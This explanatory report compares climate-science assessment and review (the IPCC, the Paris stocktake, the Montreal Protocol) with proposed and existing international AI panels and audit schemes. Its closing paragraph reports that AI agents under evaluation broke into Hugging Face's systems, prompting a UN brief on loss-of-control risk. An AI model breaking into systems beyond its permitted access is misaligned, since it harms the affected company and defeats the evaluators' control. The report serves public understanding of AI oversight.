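Actual emissions have changed less than projected emissions. By UNEP's count, 63 countries cut their emissions over the past decade, by 1.8 Gt in total, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 Gt. Emissions growth has slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since.

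### Does government approval weaken the science?

Critics have long argued that a text every government must accept will leave out too much. A strong example came in Berlin in 2014, when governments approved the summary of a report on cutting emissions but removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. Robert Stavins, an economist who had led the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that they had also cut about three-quarters of the summary's section on that subject. The full chapters kept the material.

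Some of the caution comes from scientists rather than governments. In 2013 the historians Keynyn Brysse and Naomi Oreskes, with colleagues, argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they fear that a mistaken alarm would damage their reputations. In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected 18–59 centimetres of sea-level rise this century but left out future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets, which it did not think it could estimate. The next report covered the ice sheets more fully and raised the range to 26–82 centimetres. An expert panel that did not need government approval could have made the same omission in 2007.

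The usual defence of line-by-line approval, that governments can't later disown what they have approved, is only partly true. Delegates approved the summary of the 1.5°C report in October 2018. Two months later, at a summit in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the meeting "welcome" the report. But they did not dispute particular findings, and the net-zero figures have remained the standard reference in climate talks.

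### The fight over the calendar

Governments have more power over an assessment's schedule and money than over its findings, and in the current IPCC cycle they have delayed the schedule. In the six earlier cycles, they agreed a timetable for the main reports within two years of the start. The current cycle began in July 2023, and they will still have no timetable when they meet in Singapore, at least three years and eight months later.

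The governments that want two of the reports to come out after the 2028 stocktake say poorer countries need more time. Patricia Nying'uro, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, argues that the faster schedule leaves developing countries too little time to do research, publish it and contribute to the reports. Saudi Arabia adds that the IPCC has a broader mandate than serving the stocktake. Supporters of the faster schedule reply that this cycle includes fewer special reports than the last one, and that IPCC rules call for coordination with related international meetings where possible.

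Some observers think the argument about fairness is a pretext. In Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*, a former IPCC author called resisting a deadline a "clear tactic" for playing down climate science. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, also sees obstruction but considers some of the comments on inclusion legitimate. An episode in December 2026 supports her point about inclusion. More than 30 African countries warned the IPCC that unreliable electricity and internet connections would hamper them at an online meeting, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten managed to take part.

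The IPCC decides by consensus, so a handful of governments can hold up the timetable, whether they want to protect their scientists or their oil exports. The dispute has also spread to the budget, because a spending plan tends to favour one timetable over another. Without an agreed budget, the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it has. Governments approved only partial funding in December, which the chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise". Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, described the IPCC's own announcement of the deal as "misleading", according to Carbon Brief.

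Scientists have continued drafting, so the dispute has not yet delayed the science. It is more likely to hinder the use of that science. In Dubai, governments invited the IPCC to align its work with later stocktakes, and Climate Analytics (2025) warns that failing to do so would leave room for evidence that has not gone through the same process. Some substitutes would be reputable, such as UNEP's gap reports and the International Energy Agency's figures, but governments have not approved them line by line, so a government that dislikes them can dismiss them more easily.

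### Laggards and leavers

The stocktake assesses countries' collective progress and does not identify those with weak pledges. Independent groups fill part of this gap. Climate Action Tracker, a project of Climate Analytics and another research institute, rates individual countries' targets and policies on a scale that runs down to "critically insufficient". It relies partly on data that governments report to the UN, so the official process helps outsiders identify the countries that lag. Governments can ignore these ratings, but they could also ignore official ones that carried no consequences.

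Leaving is also easy. The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined three months later and left again on 27 January 2026. On 7 January 2026, President Trump also ordered the country's exit from the underlying climate convention, which no country had ever announced it would leave. His memorandum in the Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), covers 66 bodies, including the IPCC. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) gives 2027 as the date of the exit from the convention. American lawyers disagree about whether a president can withdraw alone from a treaty that the Senate approved, and whether a successor could rejoin without another vote.

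The IPCC has no procedure for leaving, so the United States stopped taking part. According to Carbon Brief, the country missed an IPCC plenary for the first time in March 2025, nominated no authors for the current reports and paid nothing that year. It had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history, roughly $67 million. Fifty-five authors from American institutions are still working on the reports because others nominated them. Universities and charities are raising money for their travel.

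An assessment can survive this sort of departure more easily than a review can, because scientists can publish without their government's permission, while only a government can file a national report. The United States did not submit its emissions data in 2025. Robbie Andrew, a researcher at the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, thinks outsiders can closely estimate the official carbon dioxide figures as long as the country keeps publishing detailed energy statistics. Emissions of other gases, and emissions from farming and land use, are far harder to estimate.

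The climate treaties impose no trade penalty on a country that leaves. But in 2025 the Trump administration threatened countries with tariffs, and their negotiators with the loss of visas, if they backed a plan to cut emissions from shipping. Governments then delayed the plan. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at the University of Cambridge, still expects cooperation to survive the American exit because the shift to low-carbon energy is already well advanced.

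### Why the ozone treaty did better

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has a stronger record than any climate treaty. It protects the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments have since phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the protocol covers. In 2022 its scientific panel expected ozone to return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

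The Montreal Protocol at first only froze production of three halons, used in fire extinguishers, and required industrialised countries to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments signed it before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, so greater scientific certainty does not explain its success.

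Under the Montreal Protocol, separate panels assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. Governments use their reports when setting specific limits. The technology panel includes engineers from the industries concerned, who can say which uses of a chemical already have a substitute. If the panels find that faster cuts are necessary and feasible, governments can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds every party without a new treaty. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives the technology panels much of the credit for this rapid tightening.

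Checking a limit was also relatively simple. A small number of companies made CFCs in large factories, and the protocol defines a country's consumption with one formula:

**consumption = production + imports − exports**

Countries that joined could not trade the listed chemicals with countries that stayed out. A country that stayed out would lose its supply if it had no factories of its own, and would lose export markets if it did. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid the additional costs of switching. Every country eventually joined.

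There are too few treaties to prove which of these features mattered most, but Kyoto shows that some of them were not enough on their own. It also had binding limits, a defined list of gases, regular scientific assessments and, on paper, harsher penalties. It lacked limits for developing countries, restrictions on trade with non-members and a cheap replacement for fossil fuels.

Cost is probably the main reason that the ozone and climate agreements had different results. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol's benefits to the United States would be more than a hundred times its costs, mainly because of avoided skin cancers. The United States therefore had reason to act even if other countries didn't. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, came to support international limits, and it stood to sell the substitutes. Fossil fuels, by contrast,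 supplied most of the world's energy, and no company could offer a replacement on similar terms.

Trade restrictions then explain why so few countries stayed out. The economist Scott Barrett argues that the restrictions made joining the better choice for each country once enough others had joined. They might not have worked if costs had been high, because governments that expected heavy losses would have been unlikely to sign a treaty with such restrictions.

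Stricter auditing explains very little of the Montreal Protocol's success. Countries reported their own production and trade, and the protocol has no permanent team of inspectors, which is how illegal CFC-11 from eastern China at first escaped notice. By then, the treaty had already eliminated most of the world's CFC production using these self-reported figures.

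## How would the proposed AI bodies audit progress?

Most of the proposed bodies would not audit anything. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* (last updated February 2025) found that most experts who compare AI with climate change recommend a body like the IPCC instead of a treaty. A few proposals would also review what governments and companies do, and one would give auditors access to the models' inner workings.

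Suppose a developer promises to test every frontier model for its ability to help build a biological weapon, then releases one without finishing the test. Under most of the proposals, nobody would be responsible for noticing the broken promise.

### Bodies that would only assess

The International Panel on AI Safety that Suleyman and colleagues proposed in 2023 would have no power to demand information. Companies would share it because they trusted the panel to protect their intellectual property. In the essay that launched the idea, Suleyman and Schmidt argued that having a trusted body to report to would create expectations about what companies disclose, even before any law required disclosure. They also thought the panel would avoid conflicts of interest by staying out of policy.

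The panel would help produce metrics and benchmarks where no agreed ones exist. The IPCC has done something similar for climate reviewers by writing the guidelines countries use to count their emissions. Common AI metrics could be just as useful to a reviewer, but this plan doesn't include a reviewer. If the developer in the example kept quiet about its unfinished test, the panel might never find out, and if it did, it could only mention the test in its next report.

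Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, gave much the same job to a Commission on Frontier AI, one of four institutions they sketched. They noted that a recent IPCC report drew on 14,000 scientific papers, whereas there was little research on the risks of advanced AI, so a commission might first have to organise conferences and publish research agendas. Climate science is also an established discipline that can resist political pressure, and AI risk had no equivalent. They concluded that a commission with broad political representation might fail to build consensus, and that less formal panels might respond faster.

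*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) proposes two reports in response to the same difficulty. Governments are more likely to accept a report that they helped to write, but their involvement slows it down. A report that covers everything governments care about can't go deeply into the most advanced systems. One that relies on peer-reviewed research will miss much of what the companies know.

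Under the plan, the UN would publish a broad report every few years, which scientists and governments would produce together, as they do at the IPCC. It would cover AI's benefits as well as its risks, because many countries worry more about missing out on the technology than about its dangers. Independent scientists would write a second report at least once a year, solely on risks from the most advanced systems. Governments might endorse the questions it addresses but would not approve its text, so the scientists could include forecasts and scenarios that would be hard to get government delegates to approve.

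Pouget and colleagues advise against letting the UN run both reports, since political disputes could slow or compromise the technical one. The IPCC's deadlock over its own timetable suggests they are right to worry. But they found no ideal host elsewhere. The network of government AI safety institutes has close contact with AI companies but few member countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has long experience producing yearly technical reports, but China would be unlikely to join as an equal. The International Science Council is independent and open to the whole world, but much of its funding is tied to individual projects.

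They suggest getting company data into the technical report through trusted intermediaries, who could filter, combine and anonymise sensitive information before publishing it. That would suit an assessment, but it would not help someone check the developer in the example, because anonymised figures might show that one release in ten went out untested without showing which developer was responsible.

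MIT Sloan describes a plan for a Global AI Observatory that would collect another kind of evidence, in a standard worldwide database of AI incidents. The database would record harm or near misses, so it probably wouldn't show the missing test unless someone tried to misuse the model.

A UN panel could follow models other than the IPCC. United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) points to many other scientific consensus bodies from recent decades, with varying structures. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) borrowed partly from the UN's aviation and nuclear agencies in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative while governments were still negotiating the terms of the UN AI Panel. In their design, experts with no current ties to industry or government draft a yearly report, and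 a council of 40 governments votes on it. Any government on the council may add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' text takes a two-thirds majority.

With all 40 voting, that means 27 votes, so a few unhappy governments could not rewrite a finding. But the council would also need two-thirds to approve the whole report, so 14 governments could block it. That is still far more than the handful that can hold up a decision at the IPCC. When the General Assembly created the UN AI Panel later that year, it did not include a council of governments.

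Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, would leave the work to researchers through NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. Bommasani distinguishes gathering evidence, which the International AI Safety Report already does, from getting scientists to agree on what it means, which no established body was doing. Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS start with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys before and after the conference to measure how far researchers agree.

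Bommasani's two sample topics are also questions an auditor would need answered. The first is which evaluations are trustworthy. European Union law requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers don't agree on what those methods are. The second is which thresholds should decide whether a rule applies to a model. If researchers settled these questions, an outsider could judge whether the developer's biological-weapons test was good enough, as well as whether it took place. The conference has a conflict of interest, though, because it depends heavily on AI companies for money and many of its participants work for them. Bommasani thinks rules can manage this conflict.

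### Bodies that would review promises

Ho and colleagues also sketched an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set safety standards and might monitor whether countries follow them. With the least intrusive monitoring, countries would report on themselves, as under the Paris Agreement, perhaps by registering large training runs. The organisation could instead check whether each government has adopted suitable rules and enforces them, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does for air safety. With the most intrusive monitoring, inspectors would look for large data centres and visit them, much as nuclear inspectors visit reactors. Governments would be harder to persuade to accept more intrusive monitoring.

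Under the ICAO model, reviewers would question the developer's government rather than the company. They would ask whether the government had required the biological-weapons test and what it had done about the release. A government that failed the review could lose trade, because other countries might refuse AI products from places the organisation had not certified. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions suggest that this could persuade countries to join if complying was cheap enough. But the restrictions would matter most for American and Chinese models, and it is hard to imagine many countries giving those up.

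The Paris Agreement avoids this problem by letting countries choose their own targets. But according to the Harvard International Review article, countries can then set targets that are too weak or infeasible, and may avoid criticising others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. The article argues that a broad AI agreement would still be valuable as a symbol that diplomacy between rivals such as the United States and China remains possible, but it does not suggest a way to check whether countries comply.

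In 2026 Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, proposed a stricter version in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations. It would combine the flexibility of the climate agreement with the testing and verification of nuclear treaties. Its terms would include a common definition of frontier models, compulsory incident reports, shared evaluation standards, and independent tests of any system that could endanger biological safety or critical infrastructure. Technical bodies would regularly review and strengthen these terms, and political bodies could impose consequences on those who ignored their commitments.

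That would go well beyond the Paris Agreement. But Palacio does not say who would report, how often, or what the consequences would be. Agreeing on these details is the hard part. Governments took three years after the Paris summit to agree on detailed reporting and review rules for climate pledges, even though they already had common methods for counting emissions.

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, sets out the fullest review plan in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind the report, and its contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. The report puts the UN at the centre. Reviewers would regularly and publicly evaluate whether countries and international organisations follow the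 rules, carry out their policies and deliver promised development aid. A poor record would damage a country's reputation, which should also discourage governments from leaving agreements.

Companies would have to carry out standard risk assessments, share information about the risks and submit to safety audits. In an emergency, countries could jointly suspend dangerous research or stop a model's deployment. The report also proposes that obligations vary with a country's level of development, an idea borrowed from the UN climate convention.

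For compliance, however, its appendix draws on the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), not the Paris Agreement. These two would lead to very different reviews. In a WTO trade policy review, governments question a fellow member about its policies, using reports from that government and from WTO staff. The review does not enforce particular obligations. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites, take samples and compare what they find with the country's declarations. AI reviewers following the WTO model would question the developer's government, while those following the IAEA model might ask to see the test records. The framework does not specify which model to use, and it also calls for respect for national sovereignty, which would make inspections harder to agree on.

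### Auditors with access to the models

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares earlier treaty proposals and recommends its own. The proposal is called a conditional treaty because developers could continue building a powerful model only while government auditors considered its risks acceptable.

The treaty would cover models whose training used more than a set amount of computing. For most large language models, engineers can estimate that amount, counted in arithmetic operations, with a simple formula:

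**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 10 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds at 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, and this model would exceed all but the last. Under their own proposed treaty, government AI safety institutes would set the threshold.

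Cloud companies would have to report how much computing their customers use, which would give inspectors a second way to check the developer's figure. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they can train the model in about 17 days. If the cloud company's records showed that the developer had used those chips for 60 days, inspectors would want to know what else it had trained. Customs data, satellite images and visits to data centres could help inspectors find unreported computing.

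A fixed threshold would soon let powerful models through. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the computing needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a new model in four years could match one just above today's threshold while falling far below it. The institutes would have to revise the threshold often, with suggestions ranging from yearly to every couple of months.

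The treaty requires three audits of any model above the threshold. Government institutes would test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms would check the developer's security, including whether a thief could copy the model. These firms would also audit the developer's governance, including how it manages risk and whether its staff take safety seriously. The IAEA already does this at nuclear plants by reading documents and interviewing employees.

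The developer in the example would find it much harder to skip its test under this system. The institute would run its own evaluations before release, and the governance auditors could ask for the company's records. If the institute found an unacceptable risk, the governments in the treaty would have to make sure development paused.

The treaty does not define an unacceptable risk in numbers. Scholefield and colleagues point to the American nuclear regulator, whose goal for reactors is a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. They suggest that institutes could similarly ask AI developers to prove that they have kept risks below a quantified level. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure reliably for an AI model, so the decision to pause would depend on the judgement of the institute's experts.

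Other governments would also have to trust that judgement. For security reasons, an institute may be able to examine only models developed in its own country, so the American institute would audit American companies and a Chinese one would audit Chinese companies. An international body could carry out the data-centre inspections, which might reduce suspicion, but China would still not know what American auditors had seen inside a model.

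Scholefield and colleagues accept that the treaty needs both the United States and China, and that agreement may require the public and policymakers to see the risk differently. They think people may act only after AI has caused concrete harm, so they want incident reporting to begin first. They would also start security and governance audits early, because other dangerous industries already have them.

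### The proposals side by side

The table compares the proposals on the same questions and includes the Paris Agreement for reference. A dash means the proposal does not address that question.

| Proposal | Who reports | Who checks compliance | Against what | How often | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | Countries | Outside experts, then other governments | Each country's own pledge and the reporting rules | Every two years | Published findings, no penalty |
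| International Panel on AI Safety | Companies, if willing | — | — | Regular assessments, interval open | — |
| Commission on Frontier AI | — | — | — | — | — |
| Two-report plan | Companies, perhaps through intermediaries | — | — | Technical report at least yearly, UN report every few years | — |
| Oxford design for a UN panel | Industry and civil society, through advisory councils | — | — | Yearly report | — |
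| NeurIPS consensus process | — | — | — | Yearly conference, with work in between | — |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Possibly countries | Possibly the organisation | International standards | — | Possibly import restrictions or loss of access to technology |
| Harvard version of an AI Paris Agreement | — | — | — | — | — |
| Palacio's AI Paris Agreement | —, though incident reports are compulsory | Technical bodies and independent testers | Shared thresholds and evaluation standards | Regularly, interval open | Political bodies decide, content open |
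| UN-centred framework | Countries and companies | Reviewers under the UN, body not named | Commitments on rules, policy and aid | Regularly, interval open | Damage to reputation |
| Conditional treaty | Cloud companies, chip sellers and developers | Government institutes and accredited private auditors | Compute threshold, acceptable risk, security and governance requirements | For models, intervals that institutes approve; for other audits, — | Pause in development |

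The dashes mark gaps in the review proposals but not in the assessment proposals, because the assessment bodies are not meant to check promises. If a proposal calls only for "regular" review, a government could accept it and then spend years arguing about the interval.

The proposals also make little use of existing promises. The nearest equivalent to a national climate pledge is a developer's safety framework, but most of the review and audit plans would start from new international standards that governments would first have to negotiate. Palacio comes closest to the Paris approach because she wants to assess commitments that develop over time, though she does not mention these frameworks.

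### The case against an "IPCC for AI"

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, objects to creating an IPCC for AI. In the institute's *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, senior fellow James Broughel called the idea a potential "historic mistake". He argued that international panels press scientists to conform to "artificial consensuses" and push sceptics aside. In his view, the IPCC has stressed risks and played down uncertainty and good news. The institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* adds the complaint that governments can fill author teams with scientists who share their views.

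Some evidence supports this. In 2010 an independent review by the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, found that IPCC authors had expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence. Many climate studies have also relied on a very high emissions scenario that the IPCC now considers unlikely.

Other critics accuse the IPCC of the opposite bias. Pouget and colleagues mention complaints that its predictions were too optimistic because governments wanted a compromise. Bommasani cites research showing that seeking consensus can leave out extreme possibilities, because experts agree most easily about expected outcomes they can quantify. Together, these criticisms suggest that a consensus process tends to exclude views at both extremes. This would be a serious fault for AI, since experts disagree most about the extreme risks. A panel that reported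 only what everyone accepted might leave out both the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe and the argument that such fears are exaggerated.

Supporters reply that a panel need not force agreement. Bommasani points out that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before the IPCC's work brought them closer, and that people who disagree about the danger of AI can still agree on better ways to measure it. Morse and colleagues would have their experts include every credible position in the report. These are good answers for the full report, but many readers will see only a summary or a headline. The false-consensus objection is weaker against an audit, because scientists don't need to agree about the future of AI to establish whether a developer finished a test, although they do need some agreement to judge whether the test was any good.

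A second worry is that someone with an interest in the result will capture the panel. Jessica Melugin, also of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, does not expect China or the European Union to be impartial. She argued in an article for Fox News that the United States is racing China for supremacy in AI and that the EU has repeatedly fined American technology companies. Companies could also gain influence. Suleyman and Amodei were both running AI companies when they proposed their panel. Morse and colleagues would keep people with current ties to industry or government off the main expert committee, but allow up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. Banning everyone with industry ties would protect the panel's independence but exclude many of the people who understand the newest models.

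Broughel also feared that a panel might grow into a regulator that approves models before companies can sell them. Suleyman and colleagues advised against giving their panel any such authority, but they described it as purely fact-finding only "initially" and hoped it would lead to further cooperation, so the fear is understandable. Melugin adds that no small group can know everything that engineers, users and entrepreneurs know between them, and that markets cope better with surprises. This argument is weak against a panel that only publishes reports, which companies and governments can ignore, but much stronger against auditors who can halt a model's development, since a mistaken pause could delay a useful product or give a competitor an advantage.

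Palacio replies that people would refuse to fly or try new medicines if they had to rely only on the maker's good intentions. The comparison supports having independent checks, but aviation and drug regulators use tests refined over decades. An AI auditor today would sometimes have to use evaluations that experts still dispute to decide whether to stop a model, and could as easily approve a dangerous model as block a safe one.

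## What have the existing AI panels done, and may they audit anyone?

Two international panels assess AI for governments. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN AI Panel, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the first and co-chairs the second. Neither panel has the authority to demand a company's data, inspect a developer or grade a country.

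### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley wanted a shared account of what the most capable AI systems can do and what risks they pose. An interim report came out in May 2024, and the first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The second edition came out in February 2026, in time for the India summit.

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, most of them from universities and research institutes. The British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provided the secretariat. Outside specialists read early drafts. A fuller draft then went to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies and an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members came from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, Kenya and the European Union.

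These nominees could comment on the draft but could not block it. Bengio and colleagues describe the nominees' contribution as "technical feedback only" and say the writers kept full discretion over the content. Unlike an IPCC approval session, where delegates can block individual sentences, this process does not commit the nominees' governments to the result.

The 18 industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. They could correct mistakes about their own systems, but they had an interest in how the report described them. Bengio and colleagues mention no public record of comments and replies like the IPCC's. Without one, readers can't tell whether the writers softened a passage because a company objected.

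The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. The writers narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, partly to avoid overlap with the UN AI Panel. This is close to the two-report plan Pouget and colleagues proposed in 2024.

Between the two editions, the writers published short updates on capabilities and risks in October 2025 and on safeguards in November. By the 2026 edition, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The writers also found more evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks. That evidence came largely from AI companies' own security analyses, which the writers had no power to check.

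TIME reported in February 2026 that the United States took part in the first edition but declined to back the second. It is not among the 29 countries that Bengio and colleagues list as nominators. Researchers at American universities still helped write the report, much as American scientists have kept working on IPCC reports without their government's support.

### The UN AI Panel

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the panel's mandate. It provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive" report a year, based on existing research into AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and may add thematic briefs when they think it necessary. The mandate excludes military AI.

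More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied through an open call. UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and the final list covers 37 countries. At their first meeting, in March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

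The UN General Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but the United States contested the appointments. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, it requested a recorded vote and argued that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role. The United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) called the result overwhelming. Two Americans sit on the panel despite their government's objection.

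### How the panels differ from the IPCC

| | IPCC | UN AI Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Authors whom the working groups' bureaus select | The 40 members | More than 30 writers under Bengio |
| Governments' role in the text | Comment on drafts and approve the summary line by line | Give their views up to twice a year but approve nothing | Nominees comment and the writers decide |
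| Interval | Five to nine years for a full cycle | One year, with briefs in between | About one year, with updates in between |
| Subject | Climate change | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI |

In a June 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, described how the UN AI Panel came to be so independent. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel was run and a larger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. When the IPCC was founded, the United States and many developing countries had favoured government involvement.

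Bengio defended the separation at the United Nations briefing that launched the panel's first report. He argued that mixing evidence with preferences distorts the truth, citing the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. Governments can more easily disown findings they never approved. But approval did not stop four governments from refusing to welcome the IPCC's 1.5°C report, so the panel may lose little by going without it.

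The resolution also does not cover the panel's rules of procedure. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments decides how authors prepare reports, handle conflicts of interest and reach decisions. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on extensive principles for the AI panel and settled for a vague text. The text does not specify, for example, whether all 40 members must agree before the panel publishes a finding. In their first report, the members relied on a "broad consensus" and did not expect everyone to endorse every point.

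The panel also works much faster than the IPCC. It published that report four months after its first meeting, and Ressa said the members wrote it in about a month and a half. For an IPCC draft, the two rounds of review alone take at least 16 weeks. The panel called its report preliminary and planned to consult outside experts more widely afterwards, which means much of the scrutiny an IPCC report receives before publication would come later, if at all.

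Nearly all governments agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies, but Oweke notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American ones. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution neither specifies who should judge a conflict nor requires the panel to publish the disclosures. It does require donors' names to be public, and the panel lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

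In September 2026 the journalist Ahmed (2026) questioned the panel's independence on other grounds, alleging in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that it has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. This does not show that anyone changed a finding, but the panel would struggle to prove that nobody did, because its rules do not provide for an outside check.

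### What the first UN report found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. The report covers subjects from AI science to children's safety, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from different backgrounds had to agree on them. Her description fits the criticism that consensus panels leave out extreme possibilities, although the panel did warn that the gap between capabilities and risk management could lead to catastrophic outcomes.

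Much of the report is about how few people control the technology. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. The UN estimates that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main international discussions about governing AI. Most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model themselves.

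The panel found that current research does not allow a clear conclusion about AI's effect on employment. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to other workers, while Danish researchers found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel took this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. The difference may also partly reflect the groups studied, since the American figure covers only young workers.

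The panel's findings on governance matter most to anyone who wants to review progress. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, including laws, technical standards, codes of ethics and voluntary company commitments, and found that they "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". Some have no way of measuring anything, and others measure only inputs, meaning what goes into a policy rather than its results. A reviewer could therefore confirm that a developer had fully followed its safety framework without either of them knowing whether the risk had fallen.

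That finding is plausible but less precise than it sounds. It lacks the kind of confidence rating IPCC authors use, and "rarely" could mean one instrument in five or one in fifty. The panel also cites the International AI Safety Report in calling current instruments fragmented and insufficient. Besides Bengio, two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 edition of that report. Agreement between the two reports is therefore not fully independent confirmation.

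UN officials have sometimes described the report as more than an assessment. In a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said its findings about unequal access to AI's benefits were now "independently verified". The panel's members had read and weighed existing research, which is different from verifying it. According to the report, developers set their own danger thresholds with no external verification.

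### What the Global Dialogue did with the report

At the report's launch, reporters repeatedly asked why the panel made no recommendations, and one asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine AI models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the panel's role, and Ressa said "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". Five days after publishing the report, the panel presented it there at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting held on 6 and 7 July.

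Ressa promised more than the Dialogue could deliver. Under the resolution, the Dialogue is a place to discuss cooperation and share lessons. According to its *FAQ*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is not a regulatory or enforcement body. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), which reports on UN negotiations, mentioned no decision in its account of the Geneva meeting. Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities, and participants stressed cooperation based on science.

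Unlike the Paris Agreement's global stocktake, the Dialogue produces no decisions, and countries do not have to report anything to it. They also have not set a goal comparable to holding warming below 2°C. A stocktake of AI safety would therefore have no national figures to add up and no target to compare them with.

The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, should go a little further than the first, because its co-chairs must hold talks among governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for both the panel and the Dialogue. At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether both continue in their present form, although the panel's current members serve until February 2029.

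### The first thematic brief

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The panel's next publication, released on 21 September, was a brief on this incident, summarised in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

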